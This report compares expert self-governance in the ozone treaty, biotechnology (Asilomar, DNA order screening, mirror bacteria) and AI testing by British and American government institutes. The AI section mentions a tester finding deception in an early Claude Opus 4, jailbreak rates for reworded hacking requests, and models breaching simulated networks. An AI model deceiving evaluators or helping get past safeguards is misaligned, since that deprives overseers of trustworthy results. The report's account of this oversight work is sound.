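Committee members could also act on their own conclusions. Gary Taylor helped lead the committee on halons, which are ozone-depleting gases used to put out fires. He also chaired international fire-protection organisations with the authority to halt tests and training that released halons. A civil servant with the same information would first have had to persuade those organisations.

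Today's rules are meant to keep the panel's members independent. According to *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer*, a guide from the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, governments nominate members, who then serve as individuals and take no instructions from an employer or a government. They meet without observers and must work by consensus and record minority views. The panel may describe options but not recommend policy, and it can dismiss a member by a two-thirds vote.

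### What happened to the ozone layer

The treaty's executive secretary said at its annual meeting in November 2026 that countries had phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, the Ozone Secretariat reported. These chemicals last for decades, so their level in the air falls slowly. In the Antarctic stratosphere, it peaked around 2000 and has since fallen by about a third relative to the level before the ozone hole appeared, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

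The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic if policies stayed in place. The full report of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) by NOAA, the American agency for oceans and the atmosphere.

One year's ozone hole is weak evidence of a trend. WMO (2026) reports that the 2025 hole was missing 36.7 million tonnes of ozone at its worst, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to unusual winds around Antarctica and quotes a scientist's estimate that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their peak. *Fingerprinting the recovery of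 Antarctic ozone* (Wang, Solomon and colleagues, 2025) used a statistical method to separate the effect of falling levels of these chemicals from natural variation, and found that effect in the Antarctic record.

It is harder to establish what would have happened without the treaty than to establish the recovery. Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues estimated in 2009 that if production had grown by 3 percent a year, the world would have lost 17 percent of its ozone by 2020 and 67 percent by 2065. CFCs are also greenhouse gases, and Andersen and colleagues cite estimates that the treaty will have avoided 0.5 to 1.0°C of warming by mid-century, again compared with growth of about 3 percent a year.

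These figures compare the world under the treaty with one that did nothing. Consumers and a few governments had held emissions level for about nine years without a treaty, and they would surely have done more as skin cancers multiplied. The treaty's true effect is therefore smaller than the models estimate. It is probably still large, because CFCs released before people noticed the damage would have stayed in the air for decades.

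### Five explanations

Scholars have credited the treaty's success to scientific agreement, profitable substitutes, the threat of national regulation, trade penalties and payments to poorer countries. Each explanation fits some stages better than others, so the dates help to distinguish between them.

Scientific agreement put the subject on the agenda, but it could not by itself produce a common policy. In the late 1970s the United States and Sweden banned most CFC sprays, while the European Community, whose British and French producers exported CFCs, did much less even though it had access to the same research. We would expect this difference if commercial interests decided policy. The best evidence against this explanation is that DuPont's reversal in March 1988 and the tightening of the treaty in 1990 both closely followed new findings.

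The threat of American regulation explains why the industry changed its mind in 1986, and why it preferred a treaty to rules in one country, better than the idea that a few producers wanted the treaty so they could sell substitutes. DuPont had cut back its search for substitutes, and it opposed a full phase-out even after governments had signed the treaty. Substitutes made producers easier to persuade, but they became worth developing only when companies expected limits on CFCs.

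Trade penalties affected which countries joined. The protocol restricts trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it, so a country that stayed out risked losing suppliers and customers. This removed much of the advantage of leaving the cuts to others. It also fits the broader finding that treaties tend to work better when they provide for enforcement. The penalties cannot explain why the largest producing countries wrote such a treaty.

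China and India had stayed out of the treaty despite the penalties. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after governments agreed in London to create a fund that would pay poorer countries' extra costs. The money seems to have been decisive, since the science had been available to both countries for years.

The expert panels therefore worked within incentives that others had created. They did not persuade the United States to seek a treaty or India to join one. They most likely contributed by speeding up the cuts, because once governments wanted to act, engineers showed them that they could cut further and sooner than the 1987 text required.

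In a recent negotiation over funding, governments followed such advice only in part. The technology panel estimated that the fund needed between 1.23 and 1.69 billion dollars for 2027–29, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). Governments agreed on 695 million, little more than half of the panel's lowest figure, and 335 million of that was left over from earlier years. The Ozone Secretariat calls the package adequate, and the unspent money suggests that funds were not the only constraint.

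### Conflicts of interest and slow phase-outs

Members' employers or sponsors pay for their time and travel, which the panel valued in 2007 at about 2.6 million dollars a year. An engineer who reports that a substitute works may therefore help or hurt the company that pays for their participation.

The panel says that its members coped well with this. Apart from one case in 2005, its committees never recommended a larger exemption than a country had requested or than governments granted. That is a low standard, because a country can ask for more than it needs, but it does suggest that governments were at least as lenient as the committees. The panel also reports more trouble enforcing its code of conduct among government employees and their paid consultants than among people from industry. All these claims come from insiders with a reputation to protect, including Andersen, the first author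 of the 2025 paper, who helped lead the panel for many years.

The clearest failure concerned methyl bromide, a gas that farmers use to kill pests in soil. Jonathan Banks, who helped lead the committee on it, wrote that the committee became "a target of aggressive business interests intent on dominating the debate". Governments restructured the committee, but American growers kept receiving exemptions for about a decade after the 2005 deadline. Unlike circuit board makers, strawberry growers risked losing part of their output if they gave up the chemical, so here the users sided with the producers.

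Industry's preferred substitutes, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), do almost no harm to ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Without controls, they might have added up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. The ozone panels had been asked only about ozone, so a substitute could pass their assessment and still do damage elsewhere. Governments did not agree to reduce HFCs until 2016, in the Kigali Amendment. World HFC production and consumption peaked in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

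Another gap is the protocol's original exemption for chemicals that factories use up in making other products. The exemption rests on the assumption that only about 0.5 percent escapes. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) argue in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that industrial emissions are now slowing the recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that these emissions and space debris together could delay it by up to a decade.

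### How scientists caught illegal CFC-11

By 2010 every country was supposed to have stopped making CFC-11, once common in insulating foam. In 2018 NOAA scientists reported that its level in the air was falling much more slowly than expected. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year since 2012, a sign of unreported new production.

The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper. In 2019 another team used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government raided illegal plants and stepped up inspections, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen to about their earlier level.

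Independent measurement, rather than the companies' reports or the panels of engineers, exposed the cheating. It worked partly because two stations happened to be downwind. Much of the world has no such station, and WMO has warned that the ability to track ozone's recovery is disappearing as the monitoring network shrinks, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). In November 2026 governments discussed new stations and stronger measures against illegal trade but could not agree on either. They also still could not fully explain why the air contains more HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, than countries' reports imply.

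### When company engineers are useful

Industry both helped and followed, but different companies did so at different times. CFC producers mostly followed, first resisting limits and then adapting to those they expected anyway. Companies that used CFCs helped, because they knew how to replace the chemicals and usually lost little by sharing what they knew.

Four conditions seem to have made that help possible, and the other technologies in question meet them only in part.

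| Condition | Nuclear weapons | Biotechnology | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users can switch to something safer | No; states want the destructive power itself | Sometimes, as when a harmless virus can replace a dangerous one in an experiment | Sometimes, but developers compete to build more capable general systems |
| Governments have set a limit, and experts advise on how to meet it | Not for American and Russian long-range weapons since February 2026 | A treaty bans biological weapons; rules for research vary by country | Some regions have laws, but there is no global limit |
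| Outsiders can measure the result | Partly; satellites can see missile silos and seismometers can detect tests | Rarely; a small laboratory can work unseen | Rarely; outsiders usually depend on developers for access |
| Cheating or staying out is costly | For weaker states, but seldom for great powers | Seldom; the weapons treaty has no inspectors | Seldom, for a country outside any agreement |

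Certain experiments and products in biotechnology come closest to the ozone case, because a safer method exists and its users can vouch for it. Nuclear weapons are furthest from it, because a nuclear deterrent has no harmless substitute.

The companies that know the most about AI technology also make the product, so they resemble DuPont, which made CFCs, more than the electronics firms that stopped using them. Hospitals, banks and other businesses that buy AI systems might be better able to judge which jobs a safer system could do. But in the ozone case, engineers started giving that kind of advice only after governments had decided that CFC production had to fall.

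## Biotechnology: do safeguards agreed by scientists and companies hold?

In biotechnology, scientists and companies have often written safety rules before any government did. Biologists paused some of their own experiments in 1974, and DNA manufacturers agreed in 2009 to check what they sell and to whom. Both groups changed their practices, but it is much less clear how well the precautions work. The agreements also do not bind laboratories or companies that never joined them.

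### Asilomar, 1975

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join genetic material from different organisms, producing what they called recombinant DNA. The technique might yield useful organisms, such as bacteria that make insulin, but some researchers feared creating a new disease by accident. In 1974 a committee of leading molecular biologists and biochemists under Paul Berg asked colleagues to suspend the most dangerous experiments. The committee also called for an international meeting and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, according to the encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference*. Researchers suspended the experiments, the meeting took place, and the NIH set up the advisory committee.

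The pause lasted until the February 1975 meeting at the Asilomar conference centre in California. The 153 participants came by invitation. According to the encyclopedia, they were all scientists, mostly American molecular biologists, except for sixteen journalists and four lawyers. Cobb (2025), in *Money and murder*, adds that companies and government agencies sent representatives. Both accounts may be right, since those representatives could have been scientists. On either account, nobody there represented the people who lived near the laboratories.

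The scientists agreed on principles for containing risky experiments, and in June 1976 the director of the NIH turned many of them into rules, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015). A warning from scientists had therefore changed laboratory practice within about two years. The guidelines still exist and call on research institutions to set up committees that review risky experiments. Since 2013 their title has also mentioned synthetic DNA.

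It is harder to say whether this prevented any harm. The NIH relaxed the rules over the following years as laboratories gained experience and the feared dangers did not appear. If the strict rules had been preventing serious harm, we would expect to see some once they were relaxed. The danger was therefore probably smaller than the scientists feared, but they could not have known that in 1975, and pausing let them find out more while delaying research only briefly.

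Critics think the Asilomar meeting mainly kept regulation in scientists' hands. *Taking responsibility*, an essay on the meeting's legacy, argues that self-regulation may win the public's acquiescence and protect scientists' autonomy for a while, but eventually breeds distrust. According to the campaign site Inf'OGM (2025), the molecular biologist Robert Sinsheimer complained in 1975 that the meeting had not explicitly considered the wider social and ethical consequences. Money was also at stake, since Stanford University was seeking to patent the technique during the safety debate, and Genentech, the first major company to exploit it, opened in 1976.

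Elected officials also considered restricting the research. On the day the NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a heated, televised debate on banning all recombinant DNA research, which would have stopped the work at Harvard and MIT. Congress never passed a law on the subject. This fits the critics' account, but fading fear of the technique would explain it equally well. Asilomar could also have both made laboratories more careful and kept legislators away.

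### The anniversary meeting

In February 2025 Rice University, Stanford University and the Science History Institute held a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar. The programme was much wider than in 1975. According to the Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference*, it covered AI, pathogen research, biological weapons and the release of engineered organisms.

The guest list was also wider, with social scientists, artists, journalists and campaigners among about 300 participants. *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025), from the campaign site GMWatch, reports an open statement issued during the conference that challenged the meeting's democratic legitimacy and opposed letting scientists regulate themselves. One participant wrote on the same site that most of those present still worked in biotechnology.

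The 1975 meeting gave the NIH a single set of principles to turn into rules, while the 2025 meeting produced 27 separate "entreaties". Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* describes them as a reference for scholars, policymakers and the public. They don't oblige anyone to act. Each entreaty needed at least 30 named supporters, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*. That is about a tenth of the participants, so an entreaty may not reflect what most of them thought.

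### How DNA companies check their orders

A laboratory that needs a piece of DNA can send the sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and posts it. In 2002 scientists in New York State reported that they had made infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA, which meant that an attacker might no longer need to steal a virus. In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter ordered a short fragment of smallpox DNA, designed to be as harmless as possible, and had it delivered to a London address.

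According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), the companies acted both to prevent misuse and to avoid badly drafted laws. A 2004 American law against making smallpox used such a broad definition that manufacturers feared they could commit a serious crime by filling an ordinary order.

In 2009 gene synthesis companies nearly adopted a weaker way of screening orders. Two of the largest proposed that a computer compare orders with a preselected, continually updated list of dangerous sequences, with no human review. This would have been faster and cheaper, but critics said it was less effective than what many firms already did, and by September the two companies had withdrawn the proposal. In November they and three others founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose protocol requires experts to review suspicious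 orders. Price competition had pushed companies toward a lower standard, and professional criticism was enough to reverse this, at least among companies that cared about their reputation.

The consortium's members promise to do the following:

1. Compare every order with a shared database of regulated pathogens and toxins, and with at least one large public collection of sequences.
2. Have an expert examine any worrying match and decide whether to accept the order, refuse it or find out more about the customer.
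3. Check customers' identities against official lists. Anyone who wants DNA from a regulated pathogen must also pass an independent check and explain what it is for.
4. Supply that kind of DNA only to genuine laboratories doing legitimate research.
5. Keep records for eight years and report suspicious orders to the authorities.

Screening software detects familiar dangerous sequences well. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government laboratory, sent developers of screening tools a set of sequences without saying which were dangerous. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* reports that every tool detected more than 95 percent of the dangerous ones.

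Good screening software does not guarantee good practice, because a company also has to run it on every order, understand the result and question the customer. The suppliers' consortium tests companies when they apply to join, but in 2022 it did not require any later test, according to *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (Engineering Biology Research Consortium, 2022). The most direct evidence on whether the promise holds is a purchase test that most suppliers failed, including most of the consortium members tested, cited in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026).

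### The companies outside the agreement

The five founders of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium said in 2009 that they had about 80 percent of the world's capacity for making genes, according to the consortium's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. The consortium had grown to 23 members by 2022. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American think tank AEI, says only that members have the majority of capacity today.

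Zakaria and colleagues, however, report that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that an outsider can identify. The two figures can both be true because a few large companies make most of the DNA, and some of the other suppliers may also screen without saying so. But market share is the wrong measure of protection, because a malicious customer needs to find only one supplier that is careless about screening.

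Many of the suppliers outside the agreement have no objection to screening. In interviews across 15 African countries, researchers described little or no screening by the companies they used, largely because few of those countries have clear rules on it. Screening software is available for free, so the main expense is the time of the people who review the results. That expense matters more as DNA gets cheaper. If an expert's review costs 50 dollars, a company will hardly notice it on a 1,000-dollar order, but it may lose its whole profit on a 100-dollar order, and competitors that skip the review avoid that loss.

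Major American manufacturers have asked for a law that covers the whole market, partly because they already pay for screening and would like their competitors to pay too. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) welcome this support but warn that large companies could shape the rules in their own favor, since they can afford to comply more easily than small ones. They suggest public technical standards and more independent screening services, which a small company could hire instead of building its own system.

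### The law at the end of 2026

| Place | Rule | Who has to screen |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal policy of 5 November 2026, in full force from October 2027 | Companies that sell to recipients of federal life-science funding |
| United Kingdom | Government guidance of October 2024 | Nobody; the guidance is voluntary |
| European Union | Biotech Act, which the European Commission proposed in December 2025 | Every company that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU, if the act passes |

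The American policy adds outside testing and penalties, which the voluntary system lacked. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from NTI, a charity that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the rules. Researchers with federal money may buy DNA only from certified suppliers. NIST will verify the screening tools, try to defeat them, and test the suppliers. Researchers who break the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and the violation can count against their whole institution. New benchtop machines, which print DNA inside a laboratory, will have to block any job that a verified tool has not approved, apart from some limited offline use.

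The policy does not cover people who spend no federal money. They do about a quarter of American research on human pathogens, according to an estimate in *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. NIST's new duties depend on funding it may not get, and a later president could change the policy. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, a bill from one Republican and one Democrat, would instead direct the Secretary of Commerce to write binding rules for DNA suppliers. A similar bill is before the House of Representatives. Both bills will lapse unless the current Congress passes them before it ends in January 2027.

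The EU's proposal is the strictest of the three, with fines of up to 5 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027. China has no national policy, though some of its largest manufacturers belong to the consortium.

American rules can also affect foreign companies that want American customers. Mehta and Hopkins think that US requirements could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of the world's orders. The November policy will probably do less than that, because it covers only part of the American market and a company could screen only its federally funded customers.

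Sentinel Bio, a charity that funds this work, has set targets that would show whether the safeguard is improving. Its staff propose in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) that by 2030 more than 80 percent of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. The first target would still leave up to 140 of the roughly 700 suppliers not screening fully, but it would be a large advance on the 69 whose screening is publicly identifiable now.

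Even perfect screening would leave other ways to make a pathogen. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, considers screening necessary but only one measure among many, and wants more money for vaccines and for preparing hospitals (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). The evidence shows only that the agreement changed what the largest companies do and that some of them screen badly. It can't show how many attacks screening has prevented, because an attack that never happened leaves no record.

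### Repairing the screening software

Screening tools check for sequences that resemble known dangers. In 2023, while preparing for a meeting of protein scientists on biosecurity, researchers at Microsoft realised that AI programs for designing proteins might produce harmful proteins that the tools would not detect. Seeing the problem required people who knew both protein science and biosecurity.

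The researchers handled the flaw in the screening tools the way software companies handle a security vulnerability. They alerted the DNA consortium and biosecurity experts in federal agencies, and helped repair the tools before telling the public, according to *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) from AIChE, the American chemical engineers' institute. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues then published the results in *Science* as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025). The work involved four commercial DNA companies. Microsoft says the project also led to a modified form of peer review, because a full account of the flaw could have helped an attacker.

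The tools missed a large share of the redesigned proteins before the repair, but afterwards they caught nearly all of those most likely to be dangerous. The experiment was run entirely on computers, so nobody knows how many of the designs would have worked as real proteins, and the gap may have been less dangerous than the number of missed sequences suggests.

The repair has held up fairly well. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* describes a harder test that the same researchers gave the four repaired tools in 2026. Two passed without further changes, and the other two improved after an upgrade. The researchers still want new methods, because design programs keep improving and tools that look for resemblance will have more trouble keeping up.

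This project is the best-documented success among the biotechnology cases. The partners found a flaw in screening software, told the companies that could fix it, and measured the software's performance before and after the fix. Cooperation was also easy to get because the DNA companies sell molecules rather than screening software. Admitting the flaw did them little harm, and repairing it protected them from a scandal. Someone else might have found the flaw eventually, in which case the project's effect was to get it fixed sooner. The project made the world safer only to the extent that DNA suppliers screen orders with the repaired software.

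### The warning about mirror life

The scientists who warned against mirror bacteria in December 2024 were trying to stop a technology before it existed. They thought nobody could build such a cell for at least a decade. Their paper in *Science* had 38 authors, including specialists in synthetic cells, immunology, ecology, plant disease and biosecurity.

Some of the scientists who wanted to stop the research had a stake in it. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up. Her decision is stronger evidence that scientists were persuaded than a warning from people with no stake in the research, because those best placed to do the work were among those who decided against it.

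Stopping also meant giving up relatively little. No company sold mirror bacteria, and the authors did not object to research on individual mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as drugs. Scientists could keep much of the expected benefit without building a living mirror cell, much as electronics companies could keep making circuit boards without CFCs.

Scientists asked funders to state that they would not fund work towards mirror bacteria. The anniversary meeting at Asilomar discussed the subject two months later, and Rice Magazine's *Kevin Esvelt and the Spirit of Asilomar* lists mirror life among the risks that the meeting's entreaties address. But an entreaty leaves the decision with each funder and government. A grant condition would be firmer, because a laboratory that broke it could lose its funding. A law would also cover privately funded laboratories.

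The warning has therefore produced knowledge, reached people who could act, and changed the plans of at least some of them. Its effect on the danger will only be seen later. As techniques for building ordinary synthetic cells keep improving, a mirror cell will get easier to make even if nobody works on one directly. A voluntary halt would then depend on the cooperation of people who never took part in the 2024 discussions.

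### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

On 24 October 2026 the British government announced a laboratory that will use advanced AI against biological threats. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes an independent non-profit with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that applies AI to biology, will also contribute research or access to their models. A committee from universities, industry and charities will advise the laboratory, which will work with the public agencies for human health, animal health and defence science.

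Stan (2026) points out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the companies' £200 million is in kind, not cash. OpenAI is offering £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic is offering up to £100 million in credits, access and technical help. The credits are worth their face value to the laboratory only if it would otherwise have bought that much use of the models, and it cannot use them to pay a virologist's salary. The access may be worth more than the credits if it covers models that the laboratory could not otherwise pay to use.

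The arrangement gives the two companies some influence over a body that may need to criticise them. If the laboratory's staff found that one company's new model made it much easier to design a pathogen, they would have to report it even though their other projects depend on that company's tools. The announcement calls the laboratory independent and compares it with the government's AI Security Institute, but does not say whether staff could publish such a finding without the company's consent.

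The laboratory is so far only a funded plan. The announcement did not give a director, site or opening date, or say how many years the £100 million has to last. The laboratory's first two tasks are to detect new biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. This work would mainly make an outbreak less severe, whether it began in nature, in a laboratory accident or in an attack. It would do little to stop someone from starting one, unless the prospect of a fast response deterred attackers.

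Success at these tasks is easier to measure than in most work on existential risk. If the number of infections doubles every five days, detecting an outbreak 15 days earlier means finding it when it is one eighth the size. The laboratory would succeed at its first task if its system regularly gave the health agency usable warnings before existing methods did, without so many false alarms that officials began to ignore them. Success at the second can be measured by the time between identifying a pathogen and having a vaccine ready to test in people, compared with the time similar teams take without the laboratory's help. A list of papers, prototypes and partners would not show whether the laboratory had succeeded at either task.

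The laboratory could first test its system on records of past outbreaks, but that test would be too easy if the AI models' training data covered those outbreaks. Outbreaks that begin after training ends would provide a fairer test. Influenza, measles and other infections cause several every year, so the government could learn within a few years whether the warnings come earlier. These tests would not show whether the system would recognise an engineered pathogen unlike anything in nature.

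## Artificial intelligence: do joint research and testing change what companies do?

Government scientists in Britain and the United States now test some of the most capable AI models before the public can use them. They have found flaws that companies then fixed, and they have measured dangerous abilities that outsiders could otherwise only have guessed at. But companies take part voluntarily, and they usually decide themselves whether to release a model. No government had a testing programme of this kind in January 2015, when the Future of Life Institute gathered academic and company researchers in Puerto Rico to discuss the dangers of AI.

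### What each organisation can compel

The UK AI Security Institute, which published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), is a research organisation inside the government's science department. It isn't a regulator, so before a model's release it can test only what the company chooses to share.

Its American counterpart is part of the Commerce Department and also relies on voluntary agreements. It announced the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reports. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI.

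CAISI has little money and no permanent director. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute now fills in. The centre has also stopped publishing reports on how safely models perform, and in August members of Congress started asking why.

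In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. Critics fear that politicians could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre attention and money. Because the centre no longer publishes its results, outsiders would struggle to notice any tampering.

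Companies also cooperate with one another. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Its members exchange information about security threats, dangerous capabilities and safety methods. This can help companies adopt a precaution sooner than if each had to discover it alone, but the forum cannot fine a member that ignores the other members.

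The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, does for AI some of what the scientific panel does for the ozone layer. In it, about a hundred experts summarise the evidence on what AI can do, what could go wrong and how well safeguards work. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The Montreal Protocol requires governments to review their rules in light of the ozone panels' reports, but no treaty requires them to do so for the AI report, which does not recommend policies.

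National institutes formed a network in 2024, with nine countries and the European Union as its first members. They compare testing methods and try them together, so that a result from Singapore means much the same as one from London. The network has no power over companies.

New York State now has its own AI testing centre and an accompanying law. The New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, launched in November 2026, will connect more than 80 scientists who remain at their own institutions. According to *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026), donors led by Tom Secunda, a co-founder of the financial data company Bloomberg, gave 30 million dollars, and the state university system invested 25 million. The scientists will also use Empire AI, a 500-million-dollar public-private computing project. The centre can therefore start work without a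 grant from an AI developer. Anyone can test a model once it is on sale, but the centre would need the company's consent to test it earlier.

New York's RAISE Act requires more of companies than the centre does. From January 2027, large developers must register with the state, publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Those are small sums for companies worth hundreds of billions. The law does not require developers to hand over models for testing before release.

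The European Commission has the strongest formal power. Under the European Union's AI law, it can demand access to a general-purpose model for evaluation and fine a company that refuses.

### How a government test works

A test before release usually goes through these steps:

1. The company and the government body agree on what the testers may examine and what they must keep secret.
2. The company supplies a model that it has not yet released. Under the American agreements it may reduce or remove the safeguards first, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.
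3. With the safeguards off, the testers set the model dangerous tasks and count how often it succeeds. They repeat each task, because a model may fail once and succeed the next time.
4. With the safeguards on, they look for ways to make the model help with something it should refuse.
5. They report to the company in private, so that it can repair a flaw before outsiders hear of it. They may publish some of the results later.
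6. The company decides whether to release the model, and with which safeguards.

Steps 3 and 4 address different questions. A model that can do something dangerous may still be hard to misuse if its safeguards are strong, and weak safeguards matter little on a model that can't do much harm.

Testers rarely have much time to examine a system. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that set up a framework for federal officials to examine the most advanced systems for up to 30 days before release, though companies can decline (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*). The White House completed a voluntary framework in August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*) but had still not published it in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The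 public therefore could not check what companies had agreed to or whether they were doing it.

The American government has sometimes decided who gets access to a new model. In June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to only about 20 partners that the government had approved (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that officials were "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). OpenAI complied but said that this should not become the long-term default.

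Anthropic had less choice when, earlier that month, it took two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline within days of releasing them, because a directive from Trump barred foreign nationals from using them. The government can evidently compel a company when the president wants it to, but it is less clear that it had good evidence for doing so in this case. O'Brien quotes Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford, as saying that almost nobody in the field saw a factual basis for the action against Anthropic.

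### When companies acted on outside findings

The clearest examples of companies fixing flaws found by government testers date from 2025. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems*, OpenAI described how American testers found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. The flaws could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and OpenAI fixed both within one business day. British testers sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and some of those reports also led to fixes.

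In these cases the testers reported their findings to people who could act on them, and those people did. OpenAI might have found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent without outside help, but perhaps only after a criminal had. Those flaws threatened the users of one product and had little to do with human extinction. The work on biological misuse is more relevant to extinction, since a model that refuses to help design a pathogen removes one source of help. How much that lowers the danger depends on whether an attacker can find another weakness in the safeguards or switch to another company's model.

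Outside testers can also advise against a release. In spring 2025 Apollo Research, an independent group that tests models for deception, examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised the company not to use it, even internally. Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version that May. Anthropic wrote in its report on the model that Apollo's findings largely matched what its own staff had already seen, so the advice may have reinforced a decision the company was going to make anyway.

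Less detail is available for 2026. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra resists misuse better partly because outside testers found weaknesses, which the company fixed and now rechecks. In the company's own tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests for hacking help that people had disguised or reworded to get past its training, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The share that got through therefore fell nearly fivefold, from 41 to 8.5 percent. Repeated attempts raise the chance of success. If each of ten attempts had an independent 8.5 percent chance, at least one would succeed about 59 percent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to users it considers risky. The company gives no separate figure for the improvement that came from outsiders, so their contribution is unknown.

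Other findings did not stop a release. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, concluded that attackers using the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but OpenAI released the model anyway. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into the UK institute's hardest simulated network in every attempt between 10 and 13 November, and OpenAI launched it within about a week. The timing does not prove that OpenAI ignored the testers. The company can reply that it releases models with safeguards that address such findings, and the tests may have influenced which safeguards it chose.

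In these cases, companies readily made repairs that took days and protected their own customers. They give up far more by keeping a finished model off the market, and the two clear examples of this in 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Anthropic models, came after government pressure.

The action against Anthropic may discourage openness. Officials had become more worried after Anthropic itself warned that its Mythos model was skilled at finding software flaws. The company then temporarily lost the use of two products, on grounds that many specialists rejected. Laboratories in Ding's model already have a reason to keep quiet about hazards, and fear of a government order would give them another.

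### What the UK institute's hardest test established

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the UK institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built networks that were harder to attack. The hardest, called Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike the institute's earlier networks, it had no weak path planted for the model to find.

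Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for three OpenAI models:

| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that ran to the end | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

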